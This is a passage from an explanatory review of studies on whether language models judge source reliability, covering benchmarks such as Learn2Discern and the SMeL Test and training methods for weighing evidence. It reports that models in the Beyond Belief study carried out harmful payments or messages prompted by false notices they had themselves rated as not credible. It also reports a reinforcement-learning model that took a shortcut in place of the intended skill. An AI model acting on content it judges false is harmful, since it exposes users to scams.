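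Even with the best method, roughly seven in ten citations were wrong. Larger models cited better, though, and in a separate experiment accuracy was still rising when the extra text reached 16 times the size of the original.

Repetition alone didn't help. In a test on the fictional documents, Huang and colleagues trained one model on the same passages many times. It named the correct title 74.6% of the time when shown a whole document, but only 6.0% of the time when given a question and its own answer. With active indexing, these figures were 95.2% and 54.2%. A model can evidently memorise which title belongs to a text without being able to use that knowledge when it answers a question.

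Unlike ordinary training, the training in these experiments could at least let readers trace a doubtful claim to its source, as Wineburg's historian did, if the model cited reliably from memory. The model may not have learned the fact from the document it cites, though. The training also rewarded the model for naming a source regardless of the source's quality, so a model could answer 16 May, correctly cite Harnley's quiz site, and get full marks for citation.

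### Imitating a source or disbelieving it

In the experiments closest to a test of reliability, researchers put a source label before a question and measure how the answer changes. Gao and colleagues gave their finished model common-sense questions with no label, with the web address of 4chan, a message board known for offensive content, or with the address of Fact Monster, a trivia site. The model answered 54.7% correctly with no address, 53.6% with 4chan's and 60.9% with Fact Monster's. Most of the gap between the two sites came from Fact Monster raising the score, perhaps because the questions resembled a quiz. On an easy science test, most of the gap came from 4chan lowering the score.

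Invented addresses, such as "factquizmaster.com", also improved the model's average score. The model must have responded to the words in these addresses, since the sites had no track record.

Li, Cai and Shen (2026) used more detailed labels in *KoCo*. They had a small language model read each page and its address, then record the type of source, the type of content and how long the information was likely to stay valid. They then trained a model on these labels and tested it on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions.

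| Label before the question | Score |
|---|---|
| Personal post on X, opinion, short-lived | 34.75 |
| 4chan, opinion, short-lived | 35.07 |
| Reddit, discussion, short-lived | 35.35 |
| No label | 36.61 |
| Official documents, instructional, long-term | 37.89 |
| Official FAQ, instructional, long-term | 40.39 |

Li and colleagues conclude that the model had learned how the type of source relates to factual reliability. The order of the scores fits that, but the labels differ in content and lifespan as well as source. An official FAQ is also a list of questions with careful answers, the same format as the test, which may explain why it did so much better than the official documents. When the researchers left the source out of the training labels, the average over all their tests fell only from 53.48 to 53.43.

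A more basic difficulty is that the label in these tests indicates what kind of page the model should continue, so a model that gives worse answers after "4chan" is imitating 4chan. Suppose a model gives 16 May after the quiz site's address and 2 May after the council's. It has learned what each site is likely to publish, which is useful, but when someone asks about the bridge without mentioning either site, the model still has to choose between the dates.

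Imitating a source well might be a step towards choosing between sources. A model that keeps the two sites' statements apart has at least the information it would need to compare their records. In 2025, Ahdritz and Kleiman thought that more capable models trained with source labels would be well placed to learn to judge sources, but they described the existing ones as small proofs of concept that lacked modern fine-tuning. Developers have since used labels to train larger models. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), a report on a large open model, describes putting each training text's type, language, domain and source before it. The model's developers said they did this to speed up learning and make better use of data.

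A direct test of whether a model disbelieves unreliable sources would be fairly simple to design. Researchers could pretrain a model on labelled text in which one site is often wrong, another seldom is, and other documents show which is which. They would then add new claims to the training text, half appearing only on the unreliable site and half only on the reliable one, and later ask the model about them without naming either site. Krasheninnikov and colleagues' experiments were roughly like this but used random tags, fine-tuning and single facts about aliases.

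It is hard to predict whether labelling documents with their source's address would help. Slocum and colleagues' explicit warnings did little, so an address alone might do nothing. But an address that the model had seen throughout pretraining would have a track record, which those warnings lacked.

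## How well do models weigh the sources they are shown?

When a model reads documents while answering, the source's name is usually on the page, so the model only has to decide how much weight to give the source, not remember where a claim came from. Experiments from 2025 and 2026 differ widely on how well models do this. In some, models clearly favoured reputable sources, but in another, a disreputable news outlet swayed them almost as much as a reputable one.

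### One trial of Learn2Discern

The most discouraging result comes from Learn2Discern, a test that Ashkinaze and colleagues published in July 2026 after about 670,000 trials on 13 models. A trial might go like this. A program asks a model how many countries there are in Africa, and the model answers 50, although there are 54. The program then says that a certain news outlet gives the answer as 27, half the true number, and asks what the model thinks now. The model changes its answer to 40. The researchers calculate two numbers:

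shift = |first answer − second answer| = |50 − 40| = 10

improvement = |first answer − truth| − |claim − truth| = |50 − 54| − |27 − 54| = −23

The improvement is negative because 27 is further from the truth than 50, so the model should have kept its first answer. If the outlet had said 54, the improvement would have been +4.

Source discernment is the correlation, over many trials, between the shift and the outlet's rating by experts. Truth discernment is the correlation between the shift and the improvement. Both range from −1 to 1, and 0 means no relationship. A model could achieve source discernment by following a policy of shifting more for higher-rated outlets. No similar policy would work for truth discernment, because a model that could already identify which number was closer to the truth wouldn't need the outlet. High truth discernment has to come from other abilities, such as recognising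 that 27 is implausibly low.

| Model | Source discernment | Truth discernment | Correct answers kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.03 | −0.25 | 53% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.04 | −0.07 | 71% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.04 | 0.09 | 78% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.03 | −0.04 | 58% |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.03 | 0.00 | 66% |
| GPT-4o | 0.06 | 0.08 | 87% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.04 | 0.05 | 75% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.06 | 0.08 | 83% |
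| GPT-5 mini | 0.03 | 0.13 | 75% |
| GPT-5 | 0.03 | 0.22 | 92% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 0.03 | 0.05 | 73% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.03 | 0.16 | 56% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.02 | −0.01 | 54% |

The last column is the share of correct first answers that a model kept when an outlet contradicted them.

The correlations may understate how well the models weigh sources. Models left their answer unchanged in nearly half of the trials, and the size of a shift depends on the question, since a guess about a population can move by millions and a guess about a percentage by only a few points. The researchers therefore also compared pairs of outlets that made the same claim about the same question. The more reliable outlet moved the model further 51% or 52% of the time, counting ties as half. Even if half of the pairs were ties, the more reliable outlet would have moved the model further in only about 54% of the rest.

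The researchers suspect that popularity influenced models slightly more than reliability did because the models had learned to treat popularity as a stand-in for trustworthiness, but both effects are so weak that this is hard to establish.

Newer models had better truth discernment than older ones in all four pairs that Ashkinaze and colleagues compared, and larger models beat smaller ones in three of four. Source discernment showed no such trend. GPT-4o scored about twice as high as GPT-4o mini, but GPT-5 scored only slightly more than half as high as GPT-4o. The researchers suggest that better reasoning helps a model spot an implausible number, but judging an outlet takes specific knowledge that training may not supply.

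### Rating a source and using the rating

A model could have low source discernment because it lacks information about which outlets are reliable, or because it has that information but doesn't use it. To test which, Ashkinaze and colleagues told models to rate the outlet's reliability from 0 to 1 before answering again, and to shift their answers more for reliable outlets. The models' ratings had a correlation of 0.41 with the experts', so the models had some information about reliability but made many mistakes. Their shifts had a correlation of 0.46 with their own ratings, so they used their ratings, but inconsistently.

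The correlation of 0.46 may somewhat overstate how well the model weighs sources, because the model saw the claim before it rated the outlet. An absurd number could have lowered both the rating and the shift, so some of the correlation could come from the claim rather than the outlet. Bovens and Hartmann's calculation likewise reduces trust in a source when its report is unlikely.

With this prompt, source discernment (measured against the experts' ratings) rose to 0.089. That is about three times the usual figure but still close to zero. The researchers tried three other prompts:

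- **Bayesian updating.** The prompt described the outlet's statement as new evidence and its reliability as the strength of that evidence. Source discernment improved, but models changed their answers too readily and gave up more correct ones.
- **Defence.** The model had to say whether its first answer was correct before reconsidering it. It then kept more of its correct answers.
- **Step-by-step reasoning.** This improved two of the measures related to truth, without any mention of reliability.

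These require only a longer prompt, and Ashkinaze and colleagues recommend them for systems that search the web. But the Bayesian prompt reduced one kind of mistake and increased another, so a developer has to choose which kind to reduce.

The test has limits. All the answers are numbers, because the researchers needed to measure distances. The outlets are all news sites, but many of the questions aren't about news. A tabloid with poor political coverage can still copy a country's teacher-to-pupil ratio correctly, so a model might reasonably ignore the tabloid's general reputation. Four-fifths of the claims were false by design, whichever outlet supposedly made them. The models are also old by current standards; GPT-5 is the most recent of the large ones.

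The model also saw only a sentence attributing the claim to an outlet, not the article itself, and a reader might reasonably discount that as hearsay. The researchers tested for this with GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-5 mini by presenting the claim as a search result, and separately by saying that a web search had verified the attribution. Source discernment stayed close to zero in both cases.

Models made the best use of outside claims on the kinds of questions they already answered well. This matters for retrieval because developers add search mainly to fill gaps in a model's knowledge, where the model is least able to tell whether a claim is plausible and so most needs to judge the source's reliability.

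### Encyclopedias and fan fiction

Ahdritz and Kleiman gave models whole documents in their Synthetic Media Literacy Test, or SMeL Test. The documents describe invented government agencies, crimes and disasters, so no model could know the answers from training. GPT-4o wrote them in the style of seven sources, ranging from *Encyclopaedia Britannica* to fan fiction and a rambling text with no named author. In one pair, an encyclopedia entry gives an agency's annual budget as $11 billion, while a short story mentions $9.5 billion in passing. Models saw a web address above each document and were instructed to evaluate their sources and discard the less trustworthy ones.

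The test has three tasks. In the first, the only relevant document is untrustworthy, and the model should reply that it doesn't know. In the second, a good source contradicts a bad one. In the third, the model summarizes a good source and a bad one, and it fails if the summary includes a fact from the bad source. The table gives error rates with fan fiction as the bad source and *Britannica* as the good one.

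| Model | Fan fiction alone | Fan fiction contradicts *Britannica* | Summary of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 99.8% | 24.3% | 29.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 71.3% | 6.7% | 6.7% |
| o4-mini | 96.7% | 2.3% | 33.5% |
| o3 | 99.8% | 2.8% | 48.7% |

OpenAI's o3, which writes out its reasoning before answering, almost always chose *Britannica* over the story when the two disagreed. When the story was the only source, o3 copied its figure almost every time. So o3 could compare two sources well but didn't reject a bad source when it was the only one, which is the situation a chatbot faces in a data void.

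In fairness, the task instructions allowed only a bare answer or "I don't know". A person in the same position might have said that the only available figure came from a short story, which would have been more useful than either response.

Summaries were harder than direct contradictions for three of the four models, perhaps because nothing in the encyclopedia entry contradicted the extra detail from the story. In one example, Gemini 2.5 Pro's reasoning classified a fan fiction document as creative writing, to be used only if another source confirmed it. No other source did, but the final summary still included a grant programme that existed only in the story.

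When asked separately, every model could identify the better sources. Ahdritz and Kleiman conclude that models don't consistently act on their own judgements, which is consistent with the correlation of 0.46 in Learn2Discern. The gap between judgement and behaviour was smaller in models that write out their reasoning. Within a model family, size made little difference. Gemma 3 27B was hardly better than the 4B version, and Llama 3.3 70B was no better than Llama 3.1 8B.

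The researchers also used 413 pairs of real news articles, each with one article from Reuters and one from a site that fact-checkers had marked as unreliable. They planted a harmless contradiction in each pair, such as the colour of a politician's shirt. GPT-4o's error rate was 28.8% on these pairs and 20.3% on comparable synthetic documents, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's rates were 24.0% and 9.3%. Real news articles resemble each other more than an encyclopedia entry resembles an anonymous rant, so the models had probably relied partly on style to judge the synthetic documents.

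The order of the documents also affected some models' accuracy. Llama 3.3 70B was more accurate when the good source came first, by roughly 9 to 24 percentage points for *Britannica* against Reddit. GPT-4o was more accurate when the good source came last, by 15 to 29 points for Wikipedia against Reddit. Order made little difference for Gemma 3 27B and o3-mini. All the models the researchers checked made mistakes in both orders, so position explains only some of the errors. Still, the order in which a search engine ranks pages could change some models' answers.

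### One witness, shown twice

Schuster and colleagues put conflicting facts about fictional subjects into plain tables to eliminate differences in style. They recorded the probability a model gave each answer without any sources, then attributed each table to an invented source and measured how much the probability changed. They presented every pair in both orders to cancel out any preference for the first table. They tested 13 models from the Qwen2.5, OLMo 2, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 families.

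Overall, the models preferred government agencies, then newspapers, with named individuals and social media accounts last. Eleven of the 13 models preferred both agencies and newspapers to both individuals and social media accounts. All the models preferred a table with any source to one without, and they favoured newspapers with larger circulations and accounts with more followers. A person's age, sex or academic title had only weak effects.

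These preferences were consistent but not always large. In Gemma 3 4B, for example, naming a government agency against a social media account moved the probability by only 3.4 percentage points. Asking a model which source it found more credible usually produced a stronger preference in the same direction. In 38 of 195 comparisons, though, the model stated the opposite preference to the one it showed when answering.

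Schuster and colleagues then set two social media tables against one from a government agency. They arranged the social media tables in three ways and measured how far each arrangement moved the models from their original preference.

| Evidence against the government's version | Average change, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| One account's table, shown twice | 30.0 |
| Two accounts, each with its own table | 33.9 |
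| Two accounts, both named on a single table | 6.2 |

Under the rule of independence, showing one account's table a second time adds nothing, but a second account may add something. The number of witnesses is the same whether the two accounts' names appear on one table or two. The top row of the table should therefore be close to zero, and the other two rows about equal.

The models responded to how many times a text appeared and paid little attention to how many sources supported it. They treated a repeated table much like a second source, and they largely ignored a second source whose evidence appeared in the same table. For Harnley's footbridge, three web pages that each give the date as 16 May would influence the models far more than one page saying that three websites agree on that date.

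Schuster and colleagues also told the models to assess each source's credibility and not to be swayed by repetition alone. These instructions weakened the effect of repetition but usually didn't restore the original ranking. Fine-tuning one small model worked much better.

A search system could remove duplicates before the model sees them, but removing every similar page would also discard independent reports that agree.

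### When the name outweighs the article

Readers do not always want a model to strongly prefer reputable sources. Khan, Amani and colleagues (2026), in *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?*, tested 12 models, including GPT-4.1 mini and nano and models from the Llama, Phi, Mistral, Qwen and DeepSeek families. They showed each model two news stories with the same content under different outlets' names and asked which had higher journalistic standards. If the names made no difference, each outlet would win about half its comparisons. The larger models had strong preferences and broadly agreed with each other, while the smallest models had weak preferences.

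The researchers then used real coverage of 3,855 events from AllSides, a website that pairs articles from left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning outlets. Each model had to choose one of three articles on each event. Most of the larger models favoured articles from left-leaning and centrist outlets. When the researchers swapped the outlets' names, the models' choices tended to follow the names. They chose articles from right-leaning outlets more often when those articles carried the name of a left-leaning outlet.

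Telling the models not to favour any outlet had little effect and sometimes strengthened their preference. An instruction to "not be biased" doesn't specify what to do instead. In a separate test with Amazon sellers, models did respond to instructions that included a goal, such as finding the lowest price. Ashkinaze and colleagues' prompts may have had some effect for a similar reason, because each gave the model a procedure to follow.

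Khan and colleagues don't claim that the preferences are wrong, and some seem sensible. The *New England Journal of Medicine* won 96% of comparisons when the paper was about health and 19% when it was about computer vision. Other preferences look arbitrary. Some models treated a source differently depending on whether its age was given as the year it was established or as the equivalent number of years, and some preferred accounts with fewer followers.

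Names are also easy to imitate. GPT-4.1 nano chose Associated Press Fact Check in 80% of comparisons when given the full name, but in only 53% when given the organisation's handle on X. A model that doesn't connect a real handle with its owner may also fail to detect that a similar handle belongs to someone else.

A model that reads web pages as images can also respond to the logo. In *Brand-as-Memory*, Liao and Cao (2026) showed vision-language models screenshots of the same articles under the names of eight outlets and asked whether each was a credible source. The answers from their main model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, correlated at 0.88 with professional ratings. It rated *The New York Times* highest and the *National Enquirer* lowest, but overrated the *Daily Mail*. When the researchers varied the quality of the evidence in the articles, the masthead outweighed it by a factor of about 1.8 on their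 index. This is less worrying because the question was about the source, and one badly sourced article doesn't make *The New York Times* an unreliable newspaper.

### Why the results differ

Qwen2.5-VL-7B ranked outlets almost as professionals do, but Qwen2.5 7B, a related text-only model, had a source discernment of 0.03 in Learn2Discern. The experiments gave the models different tasks, and several of those differences could explain the gap.

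The results differ partly because the studies chose different sources. Liao and Cao deliberately picked four well-regarded outlets and four poorly regarded ones. With only eight outlets, the true correlation could plausibly be as low as 0.26. Learn2Discern used 132 outlets, many of them fairly obscure, and the models' ratings reached a correlation of only 0.41. Schuster and colleagues compared broad types of source, which takes even less knowledge, because a model can identify a civil registry as an official body without any information about that particular registry. A model may be able to rate a government office as more reliable than an anonymous account but not to judge which of two regional newspapers is better.

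In the experiments that found source preferences, models also had little except the source to go on. Khan and colleagues' paired stories had the same content, and Schuster and colleagues' facts were all fictional and equally plausible, so even a slight preference for one source could decide the answer. In Learn2Discern, the model had already given an answer, knew something about many of the questions, and had to decide how far to move. If a claim was three times its own estimate, it might have dismissed the claim whichever outlet it came from. That would be consistent with Bayes' rule, because evidence from a decent source can fail to overcome a very low prior probability.

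Results also depend on whether the model sees one source or two. When asked which of two documents to believe, o3 did excellently. The worst results came from Learn2Discern and the first task of the SMeL Test, which both present one source at a time and so don't prompt the model to compare.

A preference can be consistent without being strong. Schuster and colleagues' ranking shows which sources models tend to favor, while source discernment depends on how closely the size of a model's shift matches the source's rating. A model that always shifted one point further for government agencies than for other sources would have a clear ranking but could still be swayed by nearly any source.

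The low scores in Learn2Discern still matter, because search assistants often find only one page, from an outlet that isn't famous, on a subject the model already has a vague idea about.

### When the record is on the page

In *What Counts as Evidence?* (October 2026), Zhang, Jiang and Lu tested 13 models, including newer ones such as GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 4.7 and Grok 4.3. They gave the models each source's track record, so the models didn't need to know its reputation. In a typical scenario, two observers disagree about something like the location of an object. One observer's earlier reports were right seven times out of eight, and the other's were right four times out of eight, which is no better than a coin toss. The model has to say which account the evidence supports. In a second version, the observers swap records and everything else stays the same.

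If the records are taken at face value, Bayes' rule gives odds of 7 to 1 in favour of the better observer's account. A model that has to choose should therefore always side with the better observer, and swapping the records should always change its answer. The researchers measure how many percentage points the swap shifts the model's choices. They don't count any answer as correct, because the scenario never establishes what happened. In separate conversations, they also ask the model which observer has the better record.

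| Model | Identified the better source | Effect of exchanging records | Effect of independent evidence | Effect of event time | Effect of text order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 100% | 100 | 1 | 100 | 0 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 100% | 88 | 27 | 87 | 1 |
| Grok 4.3 | 100% | 73 | 18 | 58 | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 99% | 33 | 55 | 25 | 2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 6 | 70 | 68 | 14 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 99% | 1 | 9 | 52 | 44 |
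| Qwen3.8-27B | 100% | 0 | 0 | 44 | 8 |

The effects are in percentage points, and the text-order column shows the size of the effect regardless of direction. The table leaves out the smaller Qwen models and two InternVL models. These recognised the better source less often, and two of the smallest often failed to give a usable answer.

All seven models could identify the better observer almost perfectly, but the effect of this information on their answers ranged from none to a complete reversal. This is stronger evidence than Learn2Discern or the SMeL Test provides that a model can identify the more reliable source without using that information in its answers, because the scenario states the observers' record outright and both questions concern the same observers. For Qwen3.5-27B, the effect was just as small when the researchers counted only scenarios in which it had correctly identified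 the better observer.

GPT-6 Sol's result shows that a current model can use a track record exactly according to Bayes' rule when given the numbers. It doesn't show that GPT-6 Sol would do well on Learn2Discern, which requires knowing the outlets' reputations. Progress also doesn't look steady. GPT-5.4 nearly ignored the records but responded strongly to whether the evidence was independent, and Claude Opus 4.7 responded moderately to both.

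Zhang and colleagues also varied repetition and independence separately. For Qwen3.5-27B, repeating a report moved the choice by only 2 points, and having a second speaker pass on the same report moved it by about 6. When the second speaker's report came from a separate original observation, the choice moved by 59 points. This is roughly what the rule of independence requires, and much better than the results Schuster and colleagues found. The improvement may be due to newer models, but it may also be due to the scenarios, which trace each report to its original record, as ordinary web pages rarely do. GPT-6 Sol's choice moved by 42 points in the same comparison, although independence hardly affected it in the scenarios behind the table, so a model's sensitivity to a clue evidently depends on what else is in the scenario.

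Most of the stronger models gave the right answer 96% to 100% of the time when a trusted record settled the question. A developer who tested only questions with a verified answer in the documents would see almost no difference between GPT-6 Sol and Qwen3.8-27B.

The researchers then tried to make three Qwen models use the track records they were ignoring. Restating the relevant facts just before the question raised the effect of swapping those records from 1 to 26 points in Qwen3.5-27B. Arranging the same facts by source added nothing, but adding a general rule for weighing evidence raised the effect to 64 points. Qwen3.6-27B reached 65. The smaller Qwen3.5-9B hardly responded, although the rule made it more sensitive to independence. So at least some models can weigh a track record but don't unless prompted. The scenarios are artificial, and real websites don't state their own error rates.

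### Goat pens and spirits

A source's record may be accurate but irrelevant to its next claim, as the Harnley register's record on dates is to the size of the crowd. *Whom to Trust About the Unseen*, from November 2026, examines how much a source's record on one subject affects models' trust in it on another. The models were Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3, Qwen3.5-27B and Llama 3.3 70B.

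The experiment is set in Harrow, an invented village where two men, Oren and Teo, forecast the river's level each week. A log shows that one was right in 18 of 20 weeks and the other in 10. One of them then explains a local event, for example by blaming a summer fever on goat pens or on spirits from the burial ground. The model rates the explanation from 0 to 100. The effect of the record is the model's rating when the better forecaster gives the explanation minus its rating when the worse one does.

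The record made a difference of 16 to 41 points on new river forecasts. For natural causes, such as the goat pens, it made a difference of 18 to 30 points in five of the models but only 3 points in Llama. For spiritual causes, the difference was less than 6 points in every model.

Part of this could be a floor effect. Without an endorsement, the models rated the spiritual explanations between 0 and 7, and a modest likelihood ratio can't move such a low probability far. The experiment therefore included a version in which the model played a lifelong resident of a village where spirits exist, which raised the starting ratings for spiritual explanations to between 26 and 63. In Haiku, Sonnet, GPT-5 and DeepSeek, the record still had more effect on ratings of natural causes. In Qwen the gap closed, so low plausibility may fully account for that model's original gap. Playing a villager could also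 have changed the answers in other ways.

The forecaster's account of his method also mattered. When the better forecaster said that a river spirit, rather than a measuring post, told him the levels, his record counted for 5 to 18 points less on natural causes, even though his forecasts were just as accurate. An internal critic would reasonably ask how a source knows what it claims to know. But the forecaster offered no evidence for either method, so a source could gain trust simply by describing a more respectable one.

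A source's reputation also depended on the subject in another of the experiments, which used meaningless New Age statements. People in 24 countries had found such statements more credible from a scientist than from a spiritual leader. The models mostly preferred the spiritual leader, but switched to the scientist when equally meaningless statements used the vocabulary of physics. They seem to have matched the speaker to the style of the statement, which is a poor guide to expertise when the statement is meaningless.

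Skill at forecasting rivers is also unusually easy to distinguish from knowledge of spirits, yet not every model kept the two separate outside the village. After reading the river log, DeepSeek-V3 rated statements about God and the afterlife about 31 points higher when they came from the better forecaster.

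## Can models be taught to evaluate sources?

Zhang and colleagues got some models to use a track record by adding a rule to the prompt, but others hardly responded. Several teams have instead tried training or changed the model's input. Their methods differ mainly in how much they leave to the model. In the simplest, someone else has already rated every document and the model only has to use the rating.

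### Using a rating that someone else supplies

Pan, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Contexts Are Equal*, placed a credibility label (high, medium or low) before each retrieved document and trained models to use it:

1. A search program scored how relevant each document was to a question, and the researchers turned the scores into the three labels.
2. GPT-3.5 received the question, the labelled documents and the correct answer, and wrote an explanation that referred to the labels.
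3. The researchers fine-tuned small models on about 15,000 such examples, with the explanation as the text to produce.

In training, the labels reflected only relevance. For testing, the researchers lowered the labels of outdated documents and capped each label at the rating of the document's source. One test used news quiz questions, with real articles and fake ones written by language models. The table gives the share of correct answers when three-quarters of the articles were fake.

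| Model | No labels | Labels in the prompt | Trained to use labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 17.9% | 21.3% | 44.2% |
| Llama 2 13B | 20.4% | 22.7% | 48.3% |
| Llama 2 70B | 43.0% | 27.9% | – |
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 23.1% | 40.8% | – |

Labels in the prompt helped ChatGPT a lot but made the largest Llama model worse, so training seems necessary for at least some models. However, learning to use labels explains only part of the improvement from fine-tuning. Another copy of Llama 2 7B, fine-tuned on similar data without labels or explanations, scored 38.3% when the test documents had labels.

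The labels in this test were also perfect, since the researchers knew which articles were fake. A model could do well by believing whatever was labeled "high". The test therefore measures whether a model follows a rating, which is useful but much easier than producing one.

Pan and colleagues also tried deleting the low-rated documents. Across the datasets they compared, their trained model did better with every document and its rating than other models did with the low-rated documents removed. They explain that the ratings are imprecise, so deletion sometimes removes the answer. This is some evidence for weighing documents over filtering them, although most of the ratings measured relevance rather than the reliability of the source.

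A model can still ignore a label after training. Boyi Deng and colleagues (2025) proposed CrAM, which adjusts the model's attention, the internal weights that determine how strongly each part of a text affects the processing of the rest. CrAM finds the components that contribute most to passing on false information and reduces the attention they give to low-rated documents. It works without retraining but requires access to the model's internals and a rating for every document.

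A developer can also apply the ratings before the model reads anything. Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon (2026), in *Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, ranked search results by

score = similarity to the question × reliability of the source type

They set the reliability values by hand, from 0.95 for peer-reviewed work and 0.90 for government pages to 0.50 for blogs and 0.30 for AI-generated text. With these values, Harnley's register would outrank the travel blog if its similarity score were more than 56% of the blog's.

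They tested this on 120 health documents, including ten they wrote to be false but close to the test questions. The share of relevant documents among the top five results rose from 0.48 to 0.72, but a document counted as relevant if it was on the right topic, even if it was false. The share of false documents fell only from 0.32 to 0.28. It fell for four of the ten questions, stayed the same for four, and doubled from one document in five to two for the questions on cancer screening and on whether treatments work.

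The researchers suggest that reweighting can push down accurate documents with low ratings, which lets false ones rise. For example, a false user post rated 0.40 gains on an accurate page of unknown origin rated 0.35. Ten questions are too few to establish how often this happens. The false documents had accurate labels in the main test, and were harder to keep out when the researchers gave them more reputable labels.

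All these methods depend on a good rating. *CrEst* (2025) estimates each document's credibility from how closely it agrees with the others, so that nobody has to rate documents by hand. This resembles truth discovery and presumably has the same weakness, since copied pages agree very closely.

Chandra, Algazinov and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, trained a one-billion-parameter model to score web text from 0.1 to 1.0. They took each outlet's scores from three rating services, deliberately damaged many of the articles, and multiplied each score by an estimate of how much information had survived. The multiplier was 0.40 for swapping words for their opposites and 0.85 for misspelling common words. A fluent invented story may contain no such damage.

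A second model then writes reasons for the score. When the researchers changed the score it was given, for instance from 0.3 to 0.8, the reasons matched the altered score 89% of the time. They take this as a sign that the explanations are consistent with the scores, but it also suggests that the second model would write reasons for a wrong score about as readily as for a right one.

### Gathering evidence about the source

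A short report on a source is more useful than a numerical rating because it shows readers the basis for the judgment. Schlichtkrull made writing such reports a task for language models, using 6,709 background checks on media outlets from Media Bias/Fact Check, a volunteer-run website. Models wrote much better checks when they could search than when they relied on what they had learned in training. The checks helped people in a human evaluation, and they also helped models answer questions from retrieved documents.

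This automates much of lateral reading. It also lets the model match the evidence about a source to the claim in question. Government ownership, for example, is a good reason to doubt an outlet's war reporting but hardly a reason to doubt its football results. However, the reference checks reflect one website's judgements, and a search may find nothing about an obscure source such as Harnley's quiz site.

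A model that correctly judges a source to be unreliable may still act on it. In *Beyond Belief*, Kanaan, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave five models 196 false notices, including demands for payment and announcements of changed schedules. Each model rated each notice's credibility from 1 to 7. A user then asked the model to do what the notice required, using simulated tools such as those for payments and messages. When models had rated a notice 3 or lower, they still took the harmful action in 27% to 99% of cases, depending on the model.

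The next table shows how often the models acted on false notices and on matching genuine ones. The warning was a short message about misinformation.

| Model | False: no rating step | False: rating first | False: rating and warning | Genuine: rating first | Genuine: rating and warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 98% | 75% | 53% | 96% | 78% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 91% | 83% | 79% | 99% | 97% |
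| Qwen3-14B | 99% | 99% | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 97% | 72% | 52% | 99% | 92% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 48% | 29% | 7% | 89% | 48% |

Asking for a rating reduced harmful actions by 15 percentage points on average, so a test that includes this request can make a model look safer than it is in ordinary use. The warning made Gemini much safer but also stopped it from acting on almost half of the genuine notices it would otherwise have handled, so some of the improvement came from general reluctance rather than better judgement.

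Kanaan and colleagues also fine-tuned two of the models on 249 false notices paired with refusals and 249 genuine notices. The models then took fewer harmful actions when given real scams and hoaxes they hadn't seen in training. The protection was weaker without the rating step, and for Llama it varied between training runs. Part of the difficulty is specific to this set-up, in which the user had asked the model to act. A model that only has to answer a question is under less pressure to go along with a notice it distrusts.

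### Learning from a track record

An obscure source may have no reputation to look up but still have a record of right and wrong answers. Zhou, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Context Learning*, tried to teach models to use such records. The sources were other language models, so the results may not carry over to documents. A model saw the other models' answers to five earlier questions, then to a new question, which it had to answer itself.

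In the first experiments, one of two peers was always right and the other always wrong. Reinforcement learning that rewarded only correct final answers seemed to work very well. On mathematics problems where the peers showed their reasoning, Qwen 2.5-3B's accuracy rose from 56.7% to 86.5%.

To test whether the model had learned to trust the better peer, the researchers swapped the peers' roles on the new question only, so that the peer with the perfect record gave a wrong answer and the other gave a right one. A model relying on the record should have scored very low, but Qwen still scored 81.1%. On programming problems its score even rose slightly, from 86.5% to 89.2%. It had learned to compare the two new answers and had hardly used the record. But it still relied on the peers' answers, because its score on the mathematics problems fell to 48.7% when both peers were wrong.

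This is a warning to developers about rewarding only right answers. Training will strengthen whatever method gets the right answer most easily, and when a model can see a peer's reasoning, checking it may be easier than working out which peers have been right before.

Zhou and colleagues therefore divided the task in two. The model first sees only the record and writes a profile of each peer. It then sees the profiles, the new question and the new answers, but not the record. In the first stage, it earns an extra reward for correctly naming the reliable peer. With this training, Qwen answered every test question correctly in both mathematics and programming. Adding the same reward without dividing the task made the model worse, because it learned to guess the reliable peer from the new answers.

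The two-stage method also helped larger models without any training. In a harder test, three of the four peers gave wrong answers with small, deliberate errors in their reasoning. Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy on difficult science questions rose from 90% to 100% when it saw only the peers' answers, a difference of just four questions out of 40. But when the peers were ordinary models that weren't set up to give wrong answers, the method lowered Gemini's score from 90% to 85%.

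The models that used this method did rely on the peers' past accuracy. When the researchers made the peers change places again, Gemini 3 Flash's accuracy fell by more than 40 percentage points. Trusting a source for its past accuracy carries this risk, and the researchers warn that a reliable peer may later fail or come under someone else's control. Dong and colleagues' most successful falsifiers likewise followed a leader who was right about everything else.

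### Rewarding good use of evidence

Zhao and colleagues designed a reward that grades an answer's evidence with six checks, the third of which is for independence. They define a source's evidence root as where its support for the claim ultimately comes from. Two newspapers that reprint the same press release share one root, while two reporters who each gathered their own information about the same event have two. An article that cites what "several outlets report" adds no root of its own. When the researchers only counted websites, nearly every answer passed, so the check was useless.

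A judging model needs examples of every kind of failure, but few real answers failed at the later checks. Only two of the 256 Yuanbao answers failed at the sixth. The researchers therefore rewrote real answers and planted documents among the search results. At first, a simple rule based on date format, length and the absence of web clutter could identify 90.5% of the planted documents with no false alarms. A judging model might have learned to spot these documents instead of assessing evidence, so the researchers disguised them. They also found that about 81% of their early examples of bad weighing used emphatic language, which would have taught the model to penalize an emphatic tone.

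After training, a judge model with 4 billion parameters agreed with the benchmark's label in 83.9% of 1,160 cases, up from 38.3%. Zhao and colleagues then used the judge to reward Qwen3-8B during 200 training steps. The search results for each question stayed fixed, so Qwen3-8B could change only how it used them. Gemini 3.1 Pro graded Qwen3-8B's answers to 512 questions before and after this training.

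| Label | Where the answer stopped | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No valid citation | 186 | 20 |
| 2 | Only one supporting source | 42 | 4 |
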